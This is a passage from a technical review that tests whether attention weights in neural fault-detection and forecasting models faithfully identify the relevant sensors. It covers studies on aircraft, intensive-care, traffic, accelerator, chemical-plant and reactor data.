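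*LiteInception*, the study of light aircraft, uses noise to support its importance maps rather than to test their stability. In one flight with a leaking intake gasket, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered the network's confidence in the correct diagnosis from 0.85 to 0.63, and noise of 0.03 lowered it to 0.34. The maps, produced by gradients, occlusion and two related methods, became more diffuse as confidence fell. The researchers take this as validation that the maps reflect what the network used.

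That conclusion is too strong. When a network's output collapses, most quantities calculated from the network will change, whether or not they explain its decisions. It would be worrying if the maps had stayed the same, but the change alone is weak evidence that they explain the network's decisions.

The two noise levels are also not comparable, because the aircraft readings run from 0 to 1, while the turbofan readings have a standard deviation of 1. If an aircraft sensor's standard deviation is a tenth of its full range, noise of 0.03 is six times as large, relative to the sensor's normal variation, as the noise in the turbofan study. A claim that a ranking survives "5 percent noise" is therefore unclear unless the 5 percent is defined relative to a quantity such as the sensor's range or standard deviation.

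### Masking the most attended clinical variables

The most direct test of attention between variables comes from hospital data. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, forecast the next measurement of 37 variables, such as heart rate and blood sodium, for patients in intensive care. Their network has one token per variable, which holds its latest value, the time since that measurement and the recent slope. Attention acts on these tokens before any other layer has mixed them, so each weight does belong to one variable. The forecast for variable *f* is its latest value plus two corrections, one from attention over recent values and one from attention over slopes:

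$$\hat{y}_f = x_f + r_f + s_f$$

For every forecast, Joshi and Hauskrecht set the three largest attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and measured the change in mean squared error. They repeated this with the three smallest weights. Zeroing the three largest raised the error by 0.0417, with a 95 percent interval of 0.0415 to 0.0420, while zeroing the three smallest changed it by only about −0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful.

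The paper's main results table gives the network's normal error as 0.226, but in hundredths, so the actual figure is 0.00226. Masking made the error about 19 times as large. Anyone who overlooked the units would think it had raised the error by 18 percent.

If masking had only removed useful information, the error should not have risen far above that of repeating the latest value with no corrections. That simple forecast has an error of 0.0027, only a fifth more than the full network's. The masked network's error was about 0.044, or 16 times that of the simple forecast. The network's corrections were therefore making the forecast worse, which suggests that the later layers were receiving mixtures unlike any they had seen in training.

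One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. When the network forecast creatinine, a marker of kidney function, for one patient, creatinine had an attention weight of 0.84 and the next two variables had 0.04 and 0.03. Removing these three leaves about 9 percent of the original weight. Rescaling then makes the remaining weights 11 times as large, so variables that had received very little weight determine the entire correction.

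The effect also varied greatly between variables. Masking made the error 131 times as large for oxygen saturation and 47 times for sodium, but only 1.6 times for glucose and 1.2 times for troponin I, a marker of heart damage.

Joshi and Hauskrecht also evaluated a version of the network in which each variable could attend only to itself, which gives a better idea of how much information the other variables add. Its error was 5 percent higher than the full network's on the same data, and 10 percent higher on a second hospital data set. Attention to other variables therefore helps, but losing it raises error far less than the masking result seems to imply.

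Masking the three variables with the lowest attention weights is a weak baseline. In the creatinine example, 29 of the 37 variables share about 3 percent of the attention, so the three smallest weights total at most about 0.3 percent. Removing those variables could hardly affect the output, whatever they contained. Random masking would not be a much stronger baseline, because three variables chosen at random would include creatinine only about 8 percent of the time and would otherwise usually have very little combined weight.

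A more informative comparison would mask the three variables with the largest product of attention weight and gradient. In Serrano and Smith's experiments on text, this product did better than attention weights alone. If masking those three variables raised the error more than masking the three with the highest attention weights, the attention weights would be the worse ranking, even though they passed the test against the bottom three variables.

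A less disruptive way to remove a variable would be to mark it as never measured. Each token includes a flag for whether the hospital has measured that variable yet, and missing measurements are very common in these data, so the network was trained on inputs of this kind. This would work for every variable except the one being forecast, whose latest value also enters the forecast directly.

The attention weights in this network also cannot respond to a fault that changes only the readings. The queries depend only on which variable the network is forecasting, and the keys depend only on when each variable was last measured and whether enough measurements exist. The readings affect the value vectors but not the weights, so two patients with the same measurement times get identical attention weights, even if one is healthy and the other is critically ill.

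Joshi and Hauskrecht use the patient's physiology to explain the attention weights in a case of dangerously high lactate. Bicarbonate had the largest weight, 0.22, which they link to its role in buffering acid in the blood. The link is medically reasonable, but the weight would have been the same if the patient's lactate had been normal. In a chemical plant, a similar design could not give a valve a larger weight when the valve opened unusually far.

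### Replacing the weights between traffic detectors

Masking made the clinical network's output worse, but unfamiliar inputs could explain much of the decline. The evidence is easier to interpret when a network keeps working after researchers replace its attention weights. In *PRELUDE*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention weights in seven trained models, including iTransformer, which has one token per channel. The models used data from 170 road detectors to forecast the next 15 minutes of traffic flow.

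Each model forecasts a detector's flow partly from the flows at other detectors, using weights that sum to one. Song and colleagues first measured how much this lowers the error, compared with letting each detector use only its own readings. Without retraining, they then gave every detector the same set of weights, the average over all detectors, and calculated how much of the improvement remained:

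$$\rho = \frac{E_{\text{own}} - E_{\text{shared}}}{E_{\text{own}} - E_{\text{learned}}}$$

All seven models kept most of their improvement over using only a detector's own readings when shared weights replaced the learned ones. For example, if the error is 1.00 with only the detector's own readings, 0.90 with the learned weights and 0.91 with the shared weights, the model keeps 90 percent of its improvement.

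This result partly supports ranking channels by column average, since the shared weights are essentially those averages and replacing each channel's own row with them loses little. But Song and colleagues also tried making all the weights equal. With equal weights, CGTFra, the graph network whose weights had varied most between detectors, kept 94 percent of its improvement. Its original weights appeared to select particular sources for each detector, but that selection contributed almost nothing to accuracy, so a ranking based on those weights would have been nearly irrelevant to the model's performance.

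The explanation lies in what the channels have in common. During rush hour, traffic rises at almost every detector. Suppose each channel's value vector is the sum of a shared part *c* and its own part $u_j$. Because the weights sum to one,

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}(c + u_j) = c + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}u_j$$

Any set of weights preserves the shared part in full. If that part provides most of the benefit, many different rankings will work equally well.

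Song and colleagues compared two disturbances in iTransformer. Changing all the detectors together altered the attention layer's output about 126 times as much as changing only the most relevant source. With equal attention weights, the ratio would be 169. The most relevant source, as judged from the data after removing the shared trend, received the most attention for only 3.9 percent of targets.

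They then built a model that estimates the shared trend from all the detectors, subtracts it, and learns a second set of weights from the remaining signals. To test whether these weights carried information about timing, they shifted the source detectors' remaining signals in time, which keeps every value but breaks its alignment with the target. Before the shift, the part of the model that uses these weights reduced the forecast error by 1.3 to 4.1 percent in six short-term traffic tests. After the shift, it increased the error by 0.3 to 2.9 percent. The original improvement is small, but this is good evidence that it depends on when events occur at particular detectors.

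Industrial sensors also share trends, for instance from changes in production rate or outdoor temperature, so attention weights in a plant could be as interchangeable as those in traffic forecasting. Subtracting the trend first might help, but in fault detection it could also hide a fault that disturbs many sensors at once, because such a fault can look like a shared trend.

### Choosing aircraft sensors partly by gate weight

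*LiteInception* is the only one of the five studies that uses attention-like weights to choose the sensors for a fault classifier. The data come from Cessna 172 flights at a flying school, and the task is to identify which of 19 faults an aircraft has. The researchers applied a channel gate directly to 23 sensor channels, so each gate weight corresponds to one sensor. They combined the gate weights with the average size of the gradient and with mutual information, which measures how much information a channel's average, spread and extremes provide about the fault type. They kept 15 channels and retrained the same classifier.

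Accuracy rose from 69.7 percent with all 23 channels to 77.6 percent with 15, or about 81 more correct diagnoses among 1,026 test flights. The study gives a single result for each set of channels, but when the researchers trained a smaller network ten times, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the difference. The reported F1 scores are less trustworthy. For any one fault type, F1 can't exceed the average of precision and recall, so the average F1 with all 23 channels should be at most 64.4 percent, but the study reports 69.6 percent.

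Removing the eight channels clearly helped. Whether the gate weights deserve any credit is a different matter, as the stated reasons for each removal show:

| Removed channels | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Fuel quantity, left and right | High mutual information, but low gradient and gate weight |
| Engine speed | Low on all three scores |
| Outside air temperature | No causal connection with engine faults, despite high mutual information |
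| Airspeed, vertical speed, altitude, vertical acceleration | They reflect the flight, not the engine's health |

The researchers did not remove any of these channels because of gate weights alone. For the fuel quantities and engine speed, the gradient score agreed with the gate weights, and the researchers removed the other five channels on engineering grounds. They did not test selections based only on the gate, only on gradients, or only on engineering judgment, and they did not compare their choice with random sets of 15 channels. There are 490,314 such sets, and training on even 30 of them would have shown whether most sets of that size do better than all 23 channels.

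They rejected the four flight measurements partly because these are consequences of faults rather than causes. This confuses finding the cause of a fault with detecting the fault. A consequence can still be an excellent clue that a fault exists, as the cooling valve is in Fault 4 of the Tennessee Eastman Process.

The higher accuracy also illustrates that a network can use a channel in a way that makes its predictions worse. The network with 23 channels probably learned patterns in the flight data that did not carry over to new flights. A faithful ranking of that network's channels could have placed some harmful ones near the top, as with the attention branch in Won's fake-speech detector.

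Other importance scores did not provide a clear standard for judging the gate either. The researchers later compared four of them, including occlusion of whole channels, on a classifier with the 15 remaining sensors. All four placed the same three sensors in their top five for oil cooler faults, but for two kinds of intake fault, no sensor was in all four top fives. An attention ranking could therefore agree well with one accepted method and poorly with another on the same fault.

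### Removing sensors from an accelerator's power supplies

The most thorough removal test concerns the Spallation Neutron Source, a particle accelerator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Fifteen modulators supply it with high-voltage pulses, and they are consistently its second-largest source of unplanned downtime. A public data set contains 8,604 pulses, including 1,350 that came immediately before a fault. Each pulse has 4,500 time steps and 14 channels.

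In *Lightweight CNN-Based Anomaly Detection for High Voltage Converter Modulators*, Cencillo, Concepción and colleagues (2026) trained four convolutional networks to recognize the pulses that precede a fault. The first, a standard network, combines channels and filters them over time in one operation. The second filters each channel before combining the channels, and the third combines them before filtering. The fourth adds channel gates to the third. They trained each design 15 times, with different seeds and data splits, for each of the accelerator's four sections.

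They then set one channel at a time to zero and measured the drop in the area under the precision–recall curve. With all the channels, the four designs averaged between 0.77 and 0.82, while guessing would score about 0.16. The average drops were as follows:

| Channel | Standard | Filter first | Mix first | Mix first, with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic flux, phase C | 0.275 | 0.217 | 0.240 | 0.246 |
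| Capacitor-bank current | 0.241 | 0.211 | 0.283 | 0.168 |
| Output voltage | 0.209 | 0.164 | 0.177 | 0.181 |
| Switch current B+* | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.052 | 0.057 |
| Switch current A+ | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Switch current C+* | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.067 |
| Magnetic flux, phase A | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.032 | 0.048 |
| Magnetic flux, phase B | 0.062 | 0.054 | 0.041 | 0.062 |
| Rate of change of output voltage | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.064 |
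| Switch current B+ | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| Switch current A+* | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.047 |
| Switch current C+ | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Capacitor-bank voltage | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| Output current | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.051 |

The same three channels rank far above the rest in all four designs, but their order varies. The phase C flux comes first in three designs, and the capacitor-bank current comes first in the network that mixes before filtering. Adding gates to that network cut the drop for the capacitor-bank current from 0.283 to 0.168 and moved it to third place. All four designs learned from the same pulses, so the differences in order come from the networks, not the equipment. An engineer could not have predicted each network's order from knowledge of the modulators.

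Small differences in the table are not reliable. Cencillo and colleagues also removed whole groups of related channels, and one group apparently contains only the rate of change of the output voltage. Removing that group should give the same result as removing the channel alone, but the two sets of figures differ by up to 0.009. In the network that filters first, the flux leads the capacitor-bank current by only 0.006, so their order is uncertain, as is most of the order among the eleven weaker channels.

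Removing whole groups changes the picture considerably. These are the results for the standard network:

| Group | Largest drop from one channel | Sum of the separate drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six switch currents | 0.083 | 0.352 | 0.267 |
| Three magnetic fluxes | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.273 |
| Output and capacitor-bank voltages and currents | 0.241 | 0.492 | 0.346 |

No single switch current seems important when removed alone, but removing all six does about as much damage as removing the phase C flux. Someone who used the one-at-a-time ranking to save money on sensors might therefore remove all six and lose more performance than expected. In the standard network, removing either of the other two fluxes alone lowers the score by about 0.06, but removing both makes no further difference once the phase C flux is gone.

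The replacement values may cause part of these drops, because a channel set to zero becomes a flat line while the other 13 still show a pulse. The published drops are also averages over all fault types.

### Why the broadest separator was not the most important channel

Cencillo and colleagues also measured, without using a network, how well each channel separates normal pulses from faulty ones. They compared average levels using a *t* statistic, which is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference. The output voltage differed significantly for every kind of fault, so they call it the most broadly informative channel. However, all four networks depended more on the phase C flux than on the output voltage.

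As a possible explanation, Cencillo and colleagues suggest that the two measurements test different things. The *t* statistic measures how informative a channel is by itself, while removal measures the information the network can't recover from the other channels. The flux and the output voltage are strongly correlated, and in the two sections examined most closely, their correlation changed more before a fault than any other pair's. If the flux already provides part of the information in the voltage, removing the voltage can harm the network's performance less than it otherwise would.

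Their own figures suggest a simpler one. The table's labels name the component or protection signal involved in the fault, and the *t* values appear without their signs.

| Fault label | Faulty pulses | *t* for phase C flux | *t* for output voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 677 | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| DV/DT | 191 | 26.2 | 22.8 |
| SNS PPS | 126 | 17.0 | 16.7 |
| Driver | 135 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| SCR | 131 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
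| Flux | 90 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The output voltage separates faulty pulses from normal ones for more kinds of fault, but the flux separates them better in the first three rows, which contain 994 of the 1,350 faulty pulses. A network trained to catch as many faulty pulses as possible is therefore likely to rely more on the flux. Reporting the removal results by fault type would test this explanation, because if it is correct, the output voltage should matter more for the last three rows.

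Some faults don't clearly change the reading of the sensor an engineer would check first. Certain faults in the data set are named after the switch whose current is involved. In one section of the accelerator, the three most common of these caused little or no change in that current's average level. The network that mixes channels first still detected switch faults there with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the network that filters first. The useful evidence was probably in how several channels changed relative to one another, which a ranking of individual sensors can't represent.

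### A direct test with the same data

Cencillo and colleagues did not compare their gate weights with the removal results, and the gates' position makes a direct comparison impossible. Each gate acts after the network has mixed the 14 sensors into 32 or more new signals, so its weights belong to those mixtures. A rough score for sensor *c* could come from the first layer, by multiplying each mixture's average gate weight $\bar{g}_o$ by the size of the sensor's coefficient in that mixture, $P_{o,c}$:

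$$s_c = \sum_o \bar{g}_o\,|P_{o,c}|$$

This would still ignore everything the later layers do. A cleaner design would put the gate directly on the 14 channels, as *LiteInception* did with its 23, and keep the removal test and the 15 seeds. For each trained network, the researchers could then compare the gate's ranking of the channels with the drops caused by removing them.

In the existing removal results, three channels stand out and the order of the others is mostly uncertain, so a rank correlation over all 14 would largely measure noise. It would be more informative to check whether the gate ranks those same three channels highest. A random ranking would do so with a probability of 1 in 364.

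A gate that only followed the most disturbed channels might pass, because the three channels that matter most to the networks are also among the best at separating normal from faulty pulses. The order within the top three would be a harder test. The capacitor-bank current matters more than the flux in the design that mixes first, and less in the standard design. If adding a gate on the raw channels did not change either design's order, a faithful gate should rank these two channels differently in the two networks, while a gate that only reflected the data would rank them the same way in both.

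## Comparison with known connections and known fault locations

Removing a channel tests what a network relies on. To test whether attention reflects something real in the plant, researchers can compare the weights with a reference they prepared without using the network, such as a list of sensors that share a pipe or a control loop, or a record of which sensor's readings they falsified. Close agreement is then hard to dismiss as an explanation invented after seeing the weights. Poor agreement is harder to interpret, because a network can detect faults well by using relationships that are not on the list.

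### Twenty-two known connections in a chemical plant

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested attention in this way on the Tennessee Eastman Process. They trained their network only on fault-free data to reconstruct each sensor's last reading in a window, so that a large reconstruction error would signal a fault. In the network's graph attention layer, each of the 35 sensors can attend to the other 34, which gives 1,190 weights, one for each directed pair.

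They used knowledge of the plant to list 22 pairs of physically linked sensors. Eleven pairs come from control loops, eight from material flows between units, and three from energy balances or the gas laws. They then ranked all directed pairs by attention weight and counted how many of the top pairs were on the list. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs by the absolute correlation between the two sensors' readings, which requires no network.

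The expected number of hits among *k* randomly chosen pairs is 22*k*/1,190 if the 22 pairs count in one direction only, and twice that if they count in both. The last column gives both values.

| Top pairs examined | Hits by attention | Hits by correlation | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.2–0.4 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 0.4–0.7 |
| 30 | 2 | 6 | 0.6–1.1 |
| 50 | 2 | 7 | 0.9–1.8 |

Attention did about as well as chance. A random ranking would have at least two hits in its top 30 between 10 and 31 percent of the time. Correlation did much better, but it mostly found the easiest pairs, such as a liquid level and the valve that drains it. Its top 50 pairs left out 15 of the 22 known connections.

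The paper's tables list different numbers of hits for the configuration with the best detection results. The hits above are from one table, but a second table, which compares five configurations, lists only one hit in the top 30 for the same configuration. The five differ in window length, the size of the attention layer's internal vectors, and dropout, a setting that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The three with 50-step windows had one hit each, and the two with 25-step windows had none. That makes 3 hits in 150 places, compared with about 2.8 to 5.5 expected by chance, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. All five detected faults about equally well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.75 to 0.77.

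### Why attention could miss the connections

The scoring method may have put attention at a disadvantage. In the published attention matrix, a few sensors receive large weights from many others, seen as bright vertical stripes. One stripe has 34 entries, enough to fill the top 30. Because no sensor has more than five partners on the list, a top 30 filled by one stripe could score at most five hits, however well the remaining weights matched the plant. Subtracting each column's average before ranking the pairs would show whether the stripes hide weaker information about particular pairs.

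The list also leaves out the link between the reactor temperature and the reactor's cooling-water flow, which is the loop that compensates for Fault 4, and the link between the purge valve and the purge rate. A network that gave these two pairs its largest weights would get no credit for either. Ammar Khodja and colleagues checked their list against two published models of the process, but acknowledge that it is not a formally verified causal model. But these gaps can't fully explain the poor result, since correlation scored much higher on the same list.

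They suggest that training to reconstruct readings favors whatever helps with prediction over physical connection. This is plausible because a sensor's own recent readings may be enough to reconstruct its next one, and a second attention layer, over time steps, can carry information from all the sensors without passing through the first. The attention between sensors may then contribute little to the reconstruction.

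The study therefore doesn't test faithfulness. Attention could miss the plant's layout and still accurately reflect which sensors the network uses. To test faithfulness, the researchers would have to block the pairs with the largest weights and measure the increase in reconstruction error. They also scored attention only during normal operation. They plotted the matrices for all 20 faults but did not check whether the weights moved toward the part of the plant where each fault began.

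The result undermines the practice of treating a learned attention matrix as a map of the plant. A table of correlations would have given engineers a better map.

### A falsified radiation detector

The evidence for attention is more favorable in a different task, locating a sensor whose readings someone has deliberately falsified. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* uses data from six channels of a research reactor at Purdue University: four radiation detectors and two neutron measurements that indicate the reactor's power. The researchers trained a recurrent network to reconstruct 20-second windows from ten normal operating cycles. The network produces one set of attention weights for the channels and another for each channel at each second.

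They then altered a normal 300-second recording in three ways. When they made the detector above the reactor pool drift, its channel weight rose above the others as the drift grew. When they added a spike to the same detector, its weight rose again. In the hardest test, they added overlapping spikes to several detectors. In one 20-second window, the three falsified detectors had the three largest weights, which would happen 1 time in 20 if the six channels were ranked at random.

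The order of those three detectors is harder to explain. The detector that was false for all 20 seconds had a weight of 1.91, but one that was false for about 10 seconds had 1.17, and one that was false for only 4 seconds had 1.62. These are not ordinary softmax weights, since they exceed 1. The size of each spike might account for the order, but the researchers don't discuss this.

The weights over time moved in the opposite direction, averaging about 0.145 for the falsified detector during the drift and 0.17 for the others. The researchers explain that the channel weights show where the network has to focus, while the time weights show which readings it treats as reliable. Both explanations are reasonable, but an engineer would have to know in advance whether a faulty sensor should have a high or low weight.

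Attention does not rise on a faulty sensor in every design. *SARAD* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2024), which trains a Transformer to learn associations between channels, found that anomalies weaken the associations between the affected channel and the rest.

### Whether the size of the reading would be enough

The falsified detectors mostly read higher than normal, so ranking the channels by how far each was above its usual level might also have found them. The researchers report that a higher false reading produced a lower time weight, as one would expect if the weights depended only on the size of the reading.

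One observation counts against this explanation. The pool detector's reading normally rises with reactor power. About 175 seconds into the recording with overlapping spikes, its falsified reading was slightly high, but the neutron count was also high, and the time weights stayed normal. About 50 seconds in, the reading rose by a similarly small amount without a rise in power, and the time weights fell. The network had apparently learned that the same reading can be normal at one power level and abnormal at another.

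A fixed threshold could not do that, but a simple regression that predicts the pool reading from the neutron count also could. The evidence also comes from the time weights, while the claim about which sensor is faulty is based mainly on the channel weights. The other three detectors are only weakly related to reactor power, so the size of the reading might be enough for them.

A better test would freeze the pool detector at an ordinary value while the reactor's power changed. No single reading would then be unusual, and only the detector's failure to follow the power would reveal the fault. The study should also have compared attention with each channel's reconstruction error from the same network. The researchers correctly argue that such errors can spread from a faulty sensor to healthy ones, but they don't show that attention locates the faulty sensor more accurately.

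They also tried attention at several points in the network and chose the point that gave the most promising results. If they made that choice using the same falsified recordings, the reported success is probably somewhat overstated.

### When a fault spreads

A falsified sensor is the easiest kind of fault to locate because the faulty part is also the abnormal channel, whereas in most industrial faults the two are different. Ozgunay and colleagues give the example of a leaking pipe in a water network. The leak changes the flow, so several sensors give unusual readings even though they are all working correctly. These readings are symptoms of the leak, and the sensor with the most unusual reading may not be the closest to it.

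Suppose a leak lowers the pressure beside it by 2 units and the flow further downstream by 3. If the standard deviation in normal operation is 2 units for the pressure and 0.5 for the flow, the pressure is one standard deviation from normal and the flow is six. Any score that follows the size of the disturbance will rank the flow first, even though the pressure sensor is closer to the leak. This may also apply to the chemical-plant classifier of Labbaf Khaniki and colleagues, whose first attention layer probably gives the most weight to the most disturbed channels. Feedback control makes the problem worse, as in Fault 4.

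An anomaly can also spread inside the neural network, even between channels that have no connection in the plant. *Transformer-based Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Localization* (Shimillas, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) derives this for a Transformer whose tokens are time steps. Its value vectors combine all the channels, so a disturbance in one channel enters the representation of every other channel, multiplied by a learned coefficient. Ideally the coefficient would be zero for unrelated channels, but training doesn't ensure this. In the paper's example, an anomaly in one series visibly worsened the reconstruction of another with which it had zero correlation, so reconstruction error can also point to a healthy sensor.

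### Locating the channel without attention weights

Shimillas and colleagues' solution is a form of occlusion. They mask one series at a time, run the network again, and measure how much the total reconstruction error changes. If *E* is the error with all the series and $E^{(i)}$ the error with series *i* masked, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{D_i + \sum_{j \neq i} |r_{ij}|\, D_j}{\sum_j D_j}, \qquad D_i = \big(E^{(i)} - E\big)^2$$

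where $r_{ij}$ is the rank correlation between two series. The correlation term raises the scores of series related to the source, so that a false alarm is at least likely to fall near it. It can also change which series comes first. If three series have *D* values of 4, 3 and 3, and the last two have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with the first, the scores are 0.40, 0.57 and 0.57. A correction step then compares statistical features of each series, such as its trend and variance, before and around the anomaly.

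The researchers tested the method on two sets of recordings from computer servers and one artificial set. They compared it with OmniAnomaly, a recurrent network that ranks series by reconstruction error, and DAEMON, which uses Integrated Gradients. These are the F1 scores for identifying the anomalous series at each time step:

| Method | Servers, 19 series | Servers, 38 series | Artificial, 10 series |
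|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAnomaly | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| DAEMON | 0.62 | 0.68 | Not reported |
| Masking score | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Masking score with correction | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The threshold for the masking score uses the true number of anomalous series, which an operator wouldn't know, so the score would probably perform worse in practice. OmniAnomaly and DAEMON reconstructed the data less accurately, which could explain part of their disadvantage. The researchers didn't rank the series by their own Transformer's reconstruction errors, and they couldn't have ranked them by raw attention because the weights apply to time steps rather than series.

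The same group took another approach a year later. Shimillas, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Transformer for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection and Localization*, trace how each input series contributes to each reconstructed one, and call the method ALoRa-Loc. In their network, too, the attention weights belong to time steps. The researchers therefore leave them out and multiply the other learned matrices together:

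$$C = P\,\Big[\prod_{l=1}^{L}\big(W_V^{(l)} + I\big)\Big]\,W_{\text{out}}, \qquad s_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

Here *P* holds the weights that turn the input series into the network's internal features, $W_V^{(l)}$ produces the value vectors in layer *l*, the identity matrix *I* represents the skip connection, and $W_{\text{out}}$ produces the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The contribution weight $C_{ij}$ estimates how much series *i* affects the reconstruction of series *j*. It is fixed after training, so only the reconstruction errors change the ranking from window to window. The score contains no attention weights, although the method comes from an analysis of attention.

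Contribution weights can correct a misleading error but can also obscure a clear one. In both examples below, series 1 rises by one unit, series 2 stays normal, and every time step the network attends to lies within the anomaly. The first example uses the matrices from a two-series simulation in the paper, without skip connections, and the second is invented. The coefficients are listed in the order $C_{11}$, $C_{12}$, $C_{21}$, $C_{22}$.

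| Coefficients | Squared error, series 1 | Squared error, series 2 | Score, series 1 | Score, series 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65, 0.25, 0.35, 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.225 | 0.145 |

In the invented example, the network reconstructs the anomaly in series 1 almost perfectly and transfers much of it to series 2. Ranking by plain error therefore wrongly puts series 2 first, and the contribution weights correct this. With the simulation's matrices, series 1 already ranks clearly first by plain error, and the weights nearly eliminate its lead. Only an experiment can show which effect is more common in real data.

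The paper defines a version of the score that uses plain reconstruction error, but reports no results for it. It compares its method with other networks, including *SARAD*, which locates anomalies by reconstruction error, and AERCA, which looks for causal relationships between series. The table gives the hit rate, the share of the truly anomalous series that a method finds when it lists as many series as are anomalous.

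| Method | Servers, 38 series | Cloud system, 10 series | Water treatment, 51 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALoRa-Loc | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.042 |
| *SARAD* | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| AERCA | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| DAEMON | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The water-treatment data come from SWaT, a small working plant in Singapore that researchers deliberately attacked, and are the closest of the three datasets to industrial fault detection. ALoRa-Loc has the best hit rate there, but a random list would score about 0.02 if one channel was anomalous and 0.04 if two were. The results are more encouraging when each channel is judged by its highest score over a whole attack. ALoRa-Loc then found 16 percent of the anomalous channels and *SARAD* found 11 percent, though an engineer who followed ALoRa-Loc would still usually inspect the wrong equipment.

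### Ranking changes in attention

Ozgunay and colleagues use attention weights to look for an altered relationship instead of a faulty sensor. As described earlier, they compare attention in a network trained on normal data with attention in a copy retrained on the fault period. *Structured Temporal Causality for Interpretable Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) similarly measures departures from a learned pattern of normal relationships, which it combines with prediction error.

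Ozgunay and colleagues narrow down the possible explanations of a fault before ranking them by attention. The symptoms are the sensors whose prediction errors are most often unusually large during the fault. From each symptom, they trace the graph's connections backwards through other symptoms until they reach a sensor that looks normal. At least one connection along those paths must have changed. A diagnosis is a set of connections that explains every symptom and would no longer do so if any connection were removed. If one symptom could come from connections *a* or *b* and another from *b* or *c*, the possible diagnoses are *b* alone, or *a* and *c* together. The method ranks the diagnoses by their average change in attention.

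For Fault 14 of the Tennessee Eastman Process, in which the reactor's cooling-water valve sticks, the top diagnosis was the connection from the cooling-water flow to the reactor temperature. Its attention changed by 0.34, compared with 0.15 for the next diagnoses. This is the right relationship, and it gives an engineer more information than a list of abnormal sensors would. But the three symptoms were the reactor temperature, the cooling-water flow and the temperature of the water leaving the reactor, so the prediction errors had traced the fault to the cooling system before attention was used.

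The diagnosis for Fault 1, a change in the composition of feed stream 4, is less precise. The largest change in attention, 0.82, was on the connection from the separator pressure to the flow of stream 4, so the diagnosis includes the right stream. The top three diagnoses share this connection and one other, and differ only in a third, whose attention changed by 0.04, 0.02 or 0.01. Their average changes are 0.333, 0.327 and 0.323, too close to justify ranking them. In the remaining case, an attack that kept a valve closed in the SWaT plant, the leading connection was in the same stage of the plant as the valve, but none of the top three diagnoses included the valve.

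These three cases show that changes in attention can be useful, but not how often they are. Ozgunay and colleagues don't report a localization score across all the faults, or compare their ranking with one based on raw attention or changes in prediction error. They could do both with their existing data by fixing the expected connections in advance, then ranking the same candidate diagnoses by each method and at random. Repeating the retraining with several seeds would show whether the changes come from the fault or from chance, a question they leave for future work.

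Their method also assumes that every sensor is working properly. It would look for an altered relationship even if the only fault were a drifting detector, as in the reactor study. An operator who doesn't know whether the plant or an instrument has failed would need to check for both.
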